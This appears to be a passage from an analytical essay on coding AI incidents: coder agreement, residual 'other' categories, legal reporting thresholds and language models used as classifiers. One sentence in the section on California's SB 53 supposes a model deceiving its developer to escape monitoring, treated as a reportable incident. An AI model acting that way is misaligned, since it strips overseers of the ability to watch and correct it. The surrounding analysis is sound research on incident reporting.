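Interviews showed why the scores differed. C gave high marks only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion cannot settle such a difference, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Averaging doesn't help either, because a 4 and a 2 average to a 3, a score neither expert believed was right.

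That argument is more persuasive about values than about reliability. Coders can easily check whether an answer contains an explicit reminder, and a rubric could require one for a high score. A and C might then give the same scores while still disagreeing about whether the requirement is wise, because the value judgement would be built into the rubric. This is often the best available outcome for an incident database, provided the codebook states the judgement openly so that readers who reject it can recode the cases.

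The study is also limited as evidence of distinct philosophies because only one psychiatrist represents each, so it cannot separate a school of thought from a personal habit of marking high or low. The paper interprets C's high scores on the two harm scales as strictness, taking higher scores to mean more harm. But its description of the method has 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean C considered the answers the least harmful. This discrepancy doesn't affect the 163 of 170 figure or the interviews about disclaimers.

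### What a single label does to overlapping categories

When an incident fits two categories equally well and the form accepts one, coders who understand the case perfectly can still disagree. Suppose a share $s$ of incidents fit two categories and each coder picks one of the two at random. They will match on half of those incidents. If they match on all the others, their overall agreement is

$$p_a = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

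With 40 percent of incidents in the overlap, even the best-trained coders cannot be expected to agree on more than 80 percent of incidents. Agreement falls to 60 percent if one coder habitually prefers the first category and the other prefers the second.

Jiao's alpha of 0.67 for failure modes corresponds to about 40 disagreements in 150 incidents. By the same formula, roughly 80 of the 150 incidents would have to fit two failure modes equally well for random choice between them to produce all 40 disagreements. That is conceivable for incidents with several contributing failures, but vague definitions and missing facts probably account for some of the disagreements.

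A priority rule restores agreement by telling coders which category to choose when more than one fits. Jiao's team records the most "proximal" failure, which in the Kenwood case it took to be the software's error rather than the lack of a human confirmation step. But a confirmation step would have come after the false alert and closer to the armed response, so if "proximal" means nearest in time, the missing step should take priority. If it means most responsible, coders must again weigh the causes.

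Any such rule also leaves the category that wasn't chosen out of the counts. The team noted that the Character.AI chatbot had no procedure for directing a user in crisis to help, but the totals exclude this because it was a contributing failure. Readers therefore cannot tell from the primary codes how often crisis procedures were missing. Letting coders record every category that applies solves this, and they can still mark one as primary for analyses that need a single label.

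### Finding a bad boundary with a confusion table

A confusion table sets one coder's choices against the other's, category by category. Matches lie on the diagonal, and each other cell shows which two categories the coders exchanged. The numbers below are invented, for two coders who classify 100 incidents:

| | B: norm | B: governance | B: malicious | B: improper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
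| **A: norm** | 30 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| **A: governance** | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| **A: malicious** | 1 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 21 |
| **A: improper** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| **Total** | 41 | 25 | 21 | 13 | 100 |

The coders agree on 68 incidents, and kappa is 0.55. In the table, 26 of the 32 disagreements lie on two boundaries, 18 between norm and governance and 8 between malicious and improper use. A team with this result should rewrite those two pairs of definitions and keep the others unchanged.

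Common categories have more disagreements because they are common, so it helps to calculate kappa for one pair of categories at a time. For the 63 incidents that both coders put in either norm or governance, kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.91 for norm and malicious use. The coders can tell a broken norm from a malicious act but have trouble telling it from a governance failure.

The direction of the disagreements can also suggest why coders disagree. Here the 18 disagreements split 9 each way, as they would if both coders were unsure. If A had called all 18 cases "norm" and B had called them all "governance", the coders would probably be applying different rules, and asking each to explain a few cases should reveal those rules. The psychiatrists' scores were one-sided in this way.

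Merging categories that coders often confuse is the quickest way to raise kappa. Combining norm with governance raises it to 0.72, and also combining malicious with improper use raises it to 0.87. Combining norm with malicious use, which the coders seldom confuse, would lower kappa to 0.44, because it removes a distinction they made well and keeps the ones they made poorly.

Whether merging two categories is an improvement depends on who needs the distinction. Hoffmann and Frase combined actual and potential intangible harm in the CSET taxonomy because the line between them was unclear and reports often lacked the detail to draw it. Little was lost, since the separate codes would have been partly guesses, but users can no longer tell how often discrimination definitely occurred. Merging norm with governance would lose more information. A governance failure may call for enforcing an existing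 rule, while a broken norm may call for writing a new one, so the combined total would be reliable but would not help a regulator choose between them.

It is safer to keep the detailed codes and publish the merged totals beside them. Jiao and colleagues name two weak boundaries, one within the broader family of deployment failures and one within the misuse family. The totals for these families, 779 and 297 incidents, are therefore probably more reliable than the counts within them. A team that uses the table to decide which codes to merge should test the new scheme on fresh incidents, because some of the improvement in agreement will be due to chance.

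### When the category decides whether to report

Several of these boundaries now have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for certain events involving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Sidhu and colleagues set out the deadlines:

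| Law | Category | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Near miss | No duty to report |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

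The EU deadlines in Article 73 will probably have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply, because they cover only providers of those systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

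Providers of general-purpose models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty is separate and does not depend on when the high-risk rules take effect. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

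If a patient dies by suicide after a high-risk system wrongly assessed the danger as low, a provider that accepts that the system indirectly led to the death has ten days to report it under Article 73. A provider that attributes the death entirely to the illness or to a clinician's decision may conclude that it has nothing to report. In a case like the Dutch scandal, a provider that saw only financial loss would have to decide whether this was "serious harm to property", while one that recognised discrimination would have a clearer duty to report under the heading of fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, which the Commission's draft guidance was meant to remedy.

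In California the line between harm and hazard matters most. SB 53's clause on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The clause on loss of control has the same condition. But if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the incident can be reportable before anyone is hurt, provided it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. Two engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether the increase was material. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopts California's definition.

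In these cases the coder is often the company, which has a reason to prefer the milder category. US aviation has a similar division between accidents, which operators must always report, and lesser incidents, which they report voluntarily unless an authority demands a report. McGregor and colleagues suggest a lower tier for AI events, with no presumption that an incident has occurred. A regulator could waive penalties for companies that promptly report events in this tier, and decide the classification afterwards.

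## What "other", "unclear" and uncoded cases contain

A coder who can't settle on a named category can usually choose "other" or "unclear", or leave the field blank. These residual categories can be large. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, "other" accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the coded risks, depending on the question. The total alone is hard to interpret because coders can choose the same residual code for at least five reasons.

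| Why the coder used it | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No category fits | Environmental damage, in a taxonomy that omits the environment | A new category |
| Several categories fit | Energy use, which arises both before and after deployment | Letting coders record more than one |
| The text lacks the facts | A risk from "adversarial attacks", with no indication of when they occur | More sources, or a later check |
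| The case is out of scope | A heading such as "Governance - Regulation" that describes no risk | Removing the case before coding |
| The coder gave up | A long report that the coder had no time to weigh | Training, clearer rules or a second coder |

The examples about energy, attacks and governance come from Slattery and colleagues.

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Suppose 100 incidents are in "other" because the news reports don't include what went wrong. Adding ten technical causes to the list won't help coders classify any of them, and it will give coders ten more definitions to tell apart. If the 100 are there because each had two causes, further reporting will only confirm that. Out-of-scope cases also distort percentages. If 20 of 100 cases don't belong in a collection, removing them raises the share of a category with 20 genuine cases from 20 to 25 percent.

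Coders who give up are the hardest to detect, since few would record that as their reason. One way to find them is to give two coders random halves of the same collection. If one marks 25 percent of cases "unclear" and the other marks 5 percent, differences between the reports probably don't explain the gap.

### The Repository's residuals

Slattery's team coded 1,506 of the Repository's 1,725 risks to a domain, which leaves 219 without one. It coded 1,480 against the causal taxonomy, which leaves 245. The team reports that 136 of these 245 lacked the necessary information and 87 did not meet its definition of a risk. Some others were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". With this breakdown, a reader can leave the 87 out of any percentage and go back to the source documents for the 136.

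The "other" codes have no such breakdown. They account for 20 percent of the coded risks for entity, 30 percent for intent and 25 percent for timing. For timing, coders used "other" both for risks that arise before and after deployment and for risks with no stated time. A regulator would treat these differently, because the first kind may need controls at both stages and the second needs a better description.

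The line between "other" and a blank is also unclear. When a text doesn't identify what caused a risk, a coder could choose "other" for entity or leave the risk uncoded. About 120 of the coded risks (8%) have "other" for all three variables. Readers learn no more about these risks from the causal taxonomy than about the 136 that the team left uncoded.

In the team's cross-tabulation, only about half of the coded risks have named values for all three variables (entity, intent and timing). Intent is "other" for roughly 15 percent of the risks attributed to humans, 30 percent of those attributed to AI and 60 percent of those whose entity is "other". An analyst who drops risks with "other" intent before comparing human and AI intent therefore discards about twice as large a share of the AI risks as of the human risks.

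### Incidents with no recorded harm to a child

Jiao and colleagues left the category of harm to the child blank for 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4 percent) because the reports did not support a choice. They excluded these incidents from the counts of harm to children but kept them in every other count. The exclusion raises the share of the largest category (harms to representation, dignity and social identity) from 36 percent of all incidents to 39 percent of those with a code.

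More categories would probably not have helped, because the team never used 14 of the specific harms to a child already in the codebook, including stigmatization and impersonation. Missing facts are a better explanation, though perhaps not for every case. The coders assigned a harm to society in 110 of the 112 incidents, and some of those reports may describe a product or a policy without mentioning any particular child. Such reports would fall outside the scope of a list of harms to a child.

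The coders assigned a failure mode to every incident, which is surprising because news stories usually contain more about the harm than about its cause. They probably chose the most plausible cause even when there was little evidence for it, which may be one reason they agreed less on failure modes than on harms. An empty residual category can therefore mean that the doubtful cases are in the named categories, where readers can't distinguish them from the clear ones.

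### Sixteen categories inside one "other"

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* gives the most detailed account of what "other" can contain. It examines which harms of AI the world's news media report. The researchers searched for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 using 41 AI-related keywords. They kept articles from national news outlets that had a political bias rating, and could retrieve the text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each negative effect in one sentence, producing 47,731 summaries.

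Two of the researchers independently coded a random sample of 1,060 summaries. They began with 16 categories from an existing taxonomy derived from eight government policies and 16 company policies. They put summaries that fitted none of these into "other", then sorted those into new categories, which they revised, merged and split as they went. By the end of the sample, no new categories were appearing.

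Sixteen new categories held 391 of the 1,060 summaries. Another 97 summaries described no negative impact and had their own code, so they did not inflate the apparent gap in the taxonomy. Of the 963 summaries that described negative impacts, 41 percent did not fit the original taxonomy. If these had all been coded as "other", that category would have been almost three times as large as the largest named one, economic risks, which had 140.

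The largest new categories were AI governance (65 summaries), inaccurate or fabricated information (54) and existential risk (38). Environmental harm had 18 and over-reliance on AI had 10. A taxonomy built from official and corporate policies tends to miss harms that those policies do not address, so some mismatch with the news was likely.

The share of impacts that fall under "other" also depends on how detailed the categories are. The researchers later placed five of the new categories, including safety and performance, under the original taxonomy's broad headings. The remaining 11, with 328 summaries, needed new headings. At the broad level, "other" would have held 34 percent of the genuine impacts instead of 41 percent.

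Several of the new categories are missing from the published results. GPT-4o coded the rest of the summaries, and the researchers reported only the broad categories in which it had found at least 70 percent of the cases that people had identified. Six of the 12 categories met that threshold. The six omitted categories, which include the two largest new ones, AI governance and inaccurate information, hold 344 of the 963 impacts in the hand-coded sample, or 36 percent. Omitting them was reasonable given the model's errors, but the paper's charts of global coverage therefore have an unlabelled remainder almost as large as the one the researchers had sorted.

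### How much the alpha of 0.97 proves

The two coders used 31 codes, so chance agreement was about 6 percent. Their alpha implies that they disagreed on roughly 30 of the 1,060 summaries. The researchers conclude that their definitions are consistent and stable.

The score is weaker evidence than it appears because the coders measured agreement on the same cases they used to develop the categories, as in Wei and Zhou's study. The one-sentence summaries also made the task easier.

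Outsiders would probably agree less than the coders did. When GPT-4o and the coders chose different categories, the researchers usually found GPT-4o's choice plausible, which suggests that many summaries fit more than one category. The coders must have shared a sense of which one to prefer. Some written definitions also need correcting. The instructions for GPT-4o define "existential threats" and "ethical impact" in nearly the same words, as a matter of unequal access to AI. A newcomer who followed that definition would not know where to put human extinction.

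A fairer test would have outsiders use the written definitions to code a few hundred of the 46,671 summaries that were not in the sample.

### How new technology fills "other"

A residual category such as "other" can also grow while the codebook and the coders stay the same. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in that taxonomy.

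Suppose a list leaves 5 percent of incidents with older systems in "other" and has no category for a new kind of system, so all incidents with the new systems go there too. "Other" then holds about 15 percent of all incidents when the new systems account for 10 percent, and 62 percent when they account for 60 percent. The share of every named category falls, even if older systems cause as many incidents as before.

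The database's maintainers can at least tell from a growing residual that the list of categories is out of date, but they may miss this if coders stretch an old category to cover the new cases. The newest MIT subdomain, for interactions between AI systems, holds 3 percent of the Repository's risks. Before it was added, a coder could have put two colluding trading agents under "lack of capability or robustness" and left "other" unchanged. The counts would then show a false rise in unreliable systems. Frequent revision prevents this but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, makes counts from different years hard to compare.

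### Recording doubt without using "unclear"

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has no fixed list of tags, so annotators can add one when none fits. They mark a label "known" when they are nearly certain it is relevant and "potential" when their certainty is above average (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*). They also link each label to a passage in the reports and explain the choice in a comment.

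In a first batch of 41 incidents, annotators assigned about 300 labels, of which 49 percent were "known" and 51 percent "potential". A scheme that accepted only near-certain labels would have lost about half of them. An analyst can use both kinds of label to calculate a range. For example, a failure cause with 10 "known" labels and 15 "potential" ones has a count between 10 and 25.

The upper figure may be inflated because of how annotators assign "potential" labels. They first identify the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news. They then check which methods systems with the same goal used in earlier incidents, and combine this with expert knowledge to infer the likely method and cause of failure. If the first few annotators blamed biased training data for failures in face recognition, later annotators would have a reason to do the same, and the count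 of "potential" labels could grow without new evidence.

Coders may also disagree about when to apply the "potential" label. Pittaras and McGregor report no agreement score for it, but agreement on the worst-case flag in Jiao's study was weak, which suggests that people find it hard to code doubt consistently. Even a disputed "potential" label is more useful than "unclear", because readers can see which cause the annotator suspected and why.

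### The eating disorder "not otherwise specified"

Psychiatrists have dealt with a residual category larger than the specific diagnoses beside it. The fourth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, DSM-IV, had full diagnoses for anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Patients who narrowly missed the criteria for both, or had a different eating problem, received the label "eating disorder not otherwise specified". According to *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era*, a review of prevalence studies, most cases received this label. A main aim of the fifth edition, DSM-5, published in 2013, was to reduce the label's use, and the new edition made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis and loosened the criteria for anorexia.

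The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker argued in *Enacting Silence* (2007) that silences form around people in residual categories, because the classification has no formal way to represent them. For example, *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5* (Caudle, Pang and colleagues, 2015) points out that researchers neglected patients with the old label because it had no specific criteria, although they were as severely ill as other patients. A database that files fabricated information under "other" creates a similar silence, because nobody can search for those cases or notice that they are becoming more common.

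Caudle's team applied the DSM-IV and DSM-5 criteria for eating disorders to the records of 285 patients at a clinic in Melbourne. Under DSM-5, the residual category fell from 99 patients (34.7 percent) to 32 (11.2 percent), and 65 patients moved from it to anorexia. Of these, 49 had not met the DSM-IV requirement of at least three consecutive missed menstrual periods, which DSM-5 dropped. The criteria for an existing category had been too strict, so these patients did not need a new one. Maintainers of an AI taxonomy should check for overly strict criteria before they add categories.

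The size of the drop depends partly on how one researcher interpreted old records. Some patients had a body mass index above 18.5, the usual cut-off for being underweight, but the researcher counted them as having anorexia because they had restricted their food and lost weight rapidly. A stricter coder would have left more patients in the residual category, where DSM-5 lists "atypical anorexia nervosa".

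The drop also depended on the kind of patient. *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* examined about 100 people with obesity, and the residual rose from 18 percent to 21 percent. Looser criteria for anorexia could not help classify people who were far from underweight.

DSM-5 also split its residual category in two. A clinician can use "other specified" and record why the patient fits no full diagnosis, or use "unspecified" when there is too little information or the clinician prefers not to give a reason. Incident databases could copy this distinction by adding one field. The usefulness of the distinction depends on reporting the two codes separately in published counts, which Caudle and colleagues did not do for their 32 patients.

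### Redistributing ill-defined deaths

Researchers who study causes of death often leave no deaths in a residual category. *Redistribution of ill-defined deaths* (2022) explains that many national studies of disease burden use a list of causes with no entry for "unknown", so researchers have to reassign every ill-defined death to a specific cause. The codes on such deaths are called "garbage codes", a term that *Mortality trends for ischemic heart disease in China* traces to the Global Burden of Disease study of 1996.

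*Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes how the current version of that study handles garbage codes. These include impossible causes of death such as senility, symptoms such as back pain, and intermediate conditions such as heart failure. The study sorts them into four classes by how much they narrow down the cause. Sepsis is in the vaguest class because it can follow malaria, diabetes or a road injury. "Unspecified stroke" is more specific because it leaves only a short list of possibilities. In 2015 the share of registered deaths in the two vaguest classes ranged from 3.7 to 67.3 percent.

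The simplest way to reassign these deaths is in proportion to the deaths that already have valid codes. If a garbage code covers $G$ deaths, and $n_k$ deaths have a valid code for plausible cause $k$, then that cause receives

$$G \times \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}$$

additional deaths, where the sum covers all the plausible causes.

When researchers reassign deaths with ill-defined causes, their choice of plausible causes can affect the results more than the formula they use. In Germany, 26 percent of deaths in 2017 had ill-defined causes. In *Redistributing ill-defined causes of death*, Wengler, Gruhl and colleagues (2021) found that redistribution more than doubled the deaths attributed to lower respiratory infections, diabetes and stroke. Spreading the ill-defined deaths proportionally over all valid causes would have raised each cause by 35 percent. The larger increases came from decisions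 about which diseases each ill-defined code could stand for.

Such decisions can change the ranking of a country's main causes of death. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* reports that the global study's method would double the number of Dutch deaths attributed to coronary heart disease and move it from fourth place to first. The Dutch researchers chose not to redistribute deaths, partly because the result might look more precise than the underlying knowledge. The global study also does not publish the results of its redistribution for each cause, so according to *Mortality from Alcoholic Cardiomyopathy* nobody outside it can tell how many of its estimated deaths from that disease came from each garbage code.

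Redistribution is easier to defend when there is direct evidence about the ill-defined cases. In the Chinese study, chronic pulmonary heart disease accounted for 6.4 percent of deaths. Earlier research had found that in 96 percent of such deaths in China, the condition had developed from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so the researchers reassigned them all to that cause. They did not redistribute deaths from smaller garbage codes, such as senility.

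Applying the proportional method to the Repository would split the 20 percent of risks with "other" as the entity, raising the share for AI from 42 to 52.5 percent and the share for humans from 38 to 47.5 percent. But this assumes that ambiguous texts resemble clear ones, which is doubtful given the uneven pattern for intent. It also assumes that each case has a single underlying cause. That is the convention in death statistics, but some risks are in "other" because humans and AI both contribute to them, and redistribution would hide this.

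A better approach for incidents would follow the Chinese example. Researchers could collect incidents that coders had marked "unclear" but whose cause a court or official inquiry later established, and calculate how often each cause occurred. They could use those proportions to adjust the count for similar incidents, and publish the adjusted count beside the original. The adjustment would still be uncertain, because incidents that lead to an inquiry are probably more serious than most.

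### How a larger "other" can raise kappa

A team can raise its agreement score by telling coders to put difficult cases in "other". In an invented example, two coders decide whether a human or an AI system caused each of 100 incidents. Sixty incidents are clear. In the remaining 40, the human and the AI system both contributed, and the coders have to choose the main cause.

| | B: AI | B: human | Total |
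|---|---|---|---|
| **A: AI** | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| **A: human** | 5 | 54 | 59 |
| **Total** | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, and kappa is 0.79. All ten disagreements are among the 40 hard cases. Each coder names humans as the main cause in 59 incidents and AI in 41.

The team then adds a rule that incidents with both causes go in "other". The coders code the same 100 incidents again and recognise nearly all of those with both causes.

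| | B: AI | B: human | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: AI** | 30 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| **A: human** | 0 | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| **A: other** | 1 | 1 | 36 | 38 |
| **Total** | 31 | 31 | 38 | 100 |

Agreement rises to 96 incidents and kappa to 0.94, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. But the coders now agree on a named cause for only 60 incidents, down from 90, and humans and AI are named equally often. A human was the main cause in most of the hard cases, but the new table no longer shows this.

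Leaving hard cases blank can raise the score further. If the coders had left the field empty wherever they chose "other", alpha would be based only on the 60 incidents where both coders named a cause, and it would be exactly 1. The four incidents that one coder coded and the other left blank would not count as disagreements. Jiao and colleagues do not explain how they treated blanks when they calculated alpha for harm categories, so their score may leave out some such disagreements.

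The team in the example could keep both the new rule and the old finding by having coders who choose "other" also record the main cause as a second answer. The team would then publish the share of cases in "other" and a separate kappa for the second answers. In the 40 hard cases, the coders agreed on the main cause 30 times, for a kappa of 0.37. That is a poor score, but readers could use it to judge how far to trust the finding that humans were usually the main cause.

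## Language models as coders

Software assigns the codes in both the OECD monitor and the MIT tracker because there are too many reports for people to classify by hand. A language model can recode a database whenever its maintainers revise the taxonomy, which would take people months. The model's labels need the same checks as a person's, but some common ways of checking them make models look better than they are.

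### From news report to label

A program collects the text about an incident and sends it to a language model along with the codebook, which serves as the prompt (the written instructions for the task). The model returns a label for each question in a fixed format, usually with a short reason. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, some researchers repeat the request and keep the majority answer.

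*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the MIT tracker's pipeline, which made two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and chose the codes for cause, domain and subdomain. In the second, it rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the news stories had led to wrong ratings. Any harm missing from the list therefore couldn't be rated. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents. Mylius advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative until a fuller study was done.

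Allmendinger and colleagues wrote a much stricter codebook for their November 2026 study. The model receives every database record of an incident and the full text of the linked articles. For each label, it must copy the shortest supporting passage verbatim and name the source. If the passage is not in the material, the label is void. If no passage supports any value, the model must answer "unknown" instead of relying on general knowledge.

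This rule catches invented details and lets a reader check a label in seconds, but it doesn't catch errors in the articles themselves. In the Kenwood High School case, a model could have quoted *The Guardian* word for word to support the false claim that the AI system called the police. A model can also quote an article accurately and still misapply the definition.

### Eight models and ten incidents

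The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested eight models on the ten incidents in its June 2026 pilot. It scored each model against the two reviewers' consensus labels, then compared that score with how well the reviewers had agreed before their discussion.

With the original prompt, every model beat the human figure on cause, and several matched or beat it on domain and severity. On subdomain, the models that fell short missed it by about one incident. The models were weakest on the risk level under the EU AI Act, where four of them (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had a negative weighted kappa.

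A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. But with ten incidents, a coder who assigned levels at random would get a kappa below −0.3 about one time in six. The scores are therefore better evidence that these models could not apply the risk levels than that they reversed them. The errors also went in both directions, with 57 percent too low and 43 percent too high across all models and prompts.

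To fix this, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where a rating differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each separately and then all five together. With all five clarifications in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five taxonomies.

The team developed and tested these changes on the same ten incidents, so the final score is probably too high. If six prompts each had a true accuracy of 60 percent and made independent errors, the best of them would get at least eight of the ten incidents right about two-thirds of the time. Real prompts make overlapping errors, which reduces this effect, but Opus 4.6 also had the consensus answers when it wrote its clarifications, so they may fit these ten incidents better than any others. The right test is a separate set of incidents that people have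 reviewed, which the Initiative plans to set aside.

### What it takes to "meet the human baseline"

Even on new incidents, the comparison would favour the models, because it tests people on how well two fallible coders agree with each other, but tests models on how well they agree with labels that those coders have discussed and corrected.

Suppose each of two people is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64 percent of incidents. They also agree now and then by making the same mistake. If each person has accuracy $a$ and spreads their mistakes evenly over the wrong categories, then with $K$ categories they agree on a share

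$$p = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{K-1}$$

of incidents. For the seven MIT domains this is 65 percent, and for a yes-or-no question it is 68 percent. A model that is also right 80 percent of the time matches the correct label on 80 percent of incidents, so it appears much better than the people when it is exactly as good. A model that is right on only 65 percent of incidents would "meet the human baseline" for domains, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as either person.

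The size of this advantage depends on how accurate the consensus labels are. If the two people always settle on the right answer when one of them had it, 96 percent of the consensus labels are correct, and the equally accurate model matches about 77 percent of them. If they settle disagreements at random, only 80 percent are correct, the model matches 65 percent, and the advantage disappears. The comparison can even work against the model when both people misunderstand a definition in the same way. Their shared mistake raises their agreement with each other and goes into the consensus labels, so a model that applies the definition correctly is marked wrong.

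If two people answer yes-or-no questions with equal accuracy, make independent mistakes and say yes at about the correct rate, each person's kappa with the correct labels is the square root of their kappa with each other.

The correction changes the result of a second incident study. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to decide which of 1,256 incidents had happened at work. Two researchers coded 100 incidents with a kappa of 0.79, which became the reference level for the model. GPT-5 first scored 0.66 against their consensus labels, then 0.85 on the same 100 incidents after the team revised the prompt. That is above 0.79, but the square root of 0.79 is 0.89, so a typical researcher may still have been slightly more accurate than the model. A kappa of 0.85 is still good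 enough for many purposes. The rest of the study relied on the 286 incidents that GPT-5 selected.

### Fairer comparisons

The model and the person should be tested against the same labels, which neither helped to produce. The simplest way is to measure how well the model agrees with each person separately, then compare those scores with the scores for pairs of people. The MIT Initiative could do this with data it already has, because its reviewers coded the incidents independently before discussing them. Saeri's team made this comparison for company reports, and its model did well.

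Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, also compared pairs. Their framework is meant to show whether a harm is growing faster than the use of the systems that cause it. An analyst first writes a precise question, such as how many incidents involving self-driving vehicles cause injury or property damage. A model then checks whether each incident in a database has the right subject and the right kind of harm, and labels each criterion "true", "false" or "indeterminate". An incident is a full match only if both labels are "true".

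Three people rated a sample of incidents for the vehicle question, and four rated a sample for a question about chatbots. The table gives the average kappa for each kind of pair of raters.

| Judgement | Vehicles: model and person | Vehicles: two people | Chatbots: model and person | Chatbots: two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Right kind of harm | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
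| Full match | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other, but it was much worse at judging the kind of harm for vehicles. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the model to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. A disagreement between those two answers lowers the scores in the first two rows but not the third, because neither answer produces a full match.

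Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. They tested one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a single run, and had only three to six pairs of people per question. One person agreed perfectly with the model on full matches for chatbots, so the researchers suspected that this rater had seen the model's labels.

The kappas also don't cover the model's estimates of how many times a harm occurred in each incident, which can make the total unusable even when a coder identifies the right incidents. For a question about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the model found 12 full matches in 2025 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total. Almost all of those harms came from two entries about general patterns, one of them an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

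A more formal procedure is the alternative annotator test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed. It needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 cases. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have all coded 100 incidents:

1. Set Ann's codes aside. For each incident, check whether the model or Ann matches more of the codes from Ben and Cal. A tie counts for both.
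2. Calculate the share of incidents on which the model did at least as well as Ann, and the share on which Ann did at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ann's share, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. The model beats Ann if its share is significantly larger than her reduced share.
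5. Repeat this for Ben and Cal, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Because the allowance for experts is 0.2, a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than every expert, so a pass means that the model is good enough for its price. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt.

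The original test requires the same people to code all the cases, which volunteers at an incident database seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human codes for each case and calculates alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's code and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on thousands of random resamples. The model passes if the results show with 95 percent confidence that the swap increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10 percent.

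Omar and colleagues ran the test on 201 combinations of model and dataset, and the model passed in 35 percent of them. The pass rate rose to 47 percent when they used the best of five prompting techniques for each model, though some of that gain may come from choosing the technique after seeing the results. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one taxonomy still needs testing on the next. About 100 cases were often enough for the test.

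Both tests treat the agreement among people as the standard. If people and the model all make the same mistake, the model passes.

### The study of 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm they later caused. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents from three databases, then analyzed the 1,901 that involved companies with filings to the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. In half of these incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk.

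To check the coding, one person coded 100 incidents, which gave the kappa of 0.92 mentioned earlier. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also coded a fixed 10 percent sample, and the researchers settled disagreements between the two models by hand. Over three runs, kappa between the models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk (the 24 MIT subdomains), 0.76 to 0.83 for who was harmed and 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system.

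These are high scores for such a detailed scheme, and the models are newer than those in the MIT pilot. But the 0.92 figure combines all the labels, so the score for a single label, such as the deployer, could still be low.

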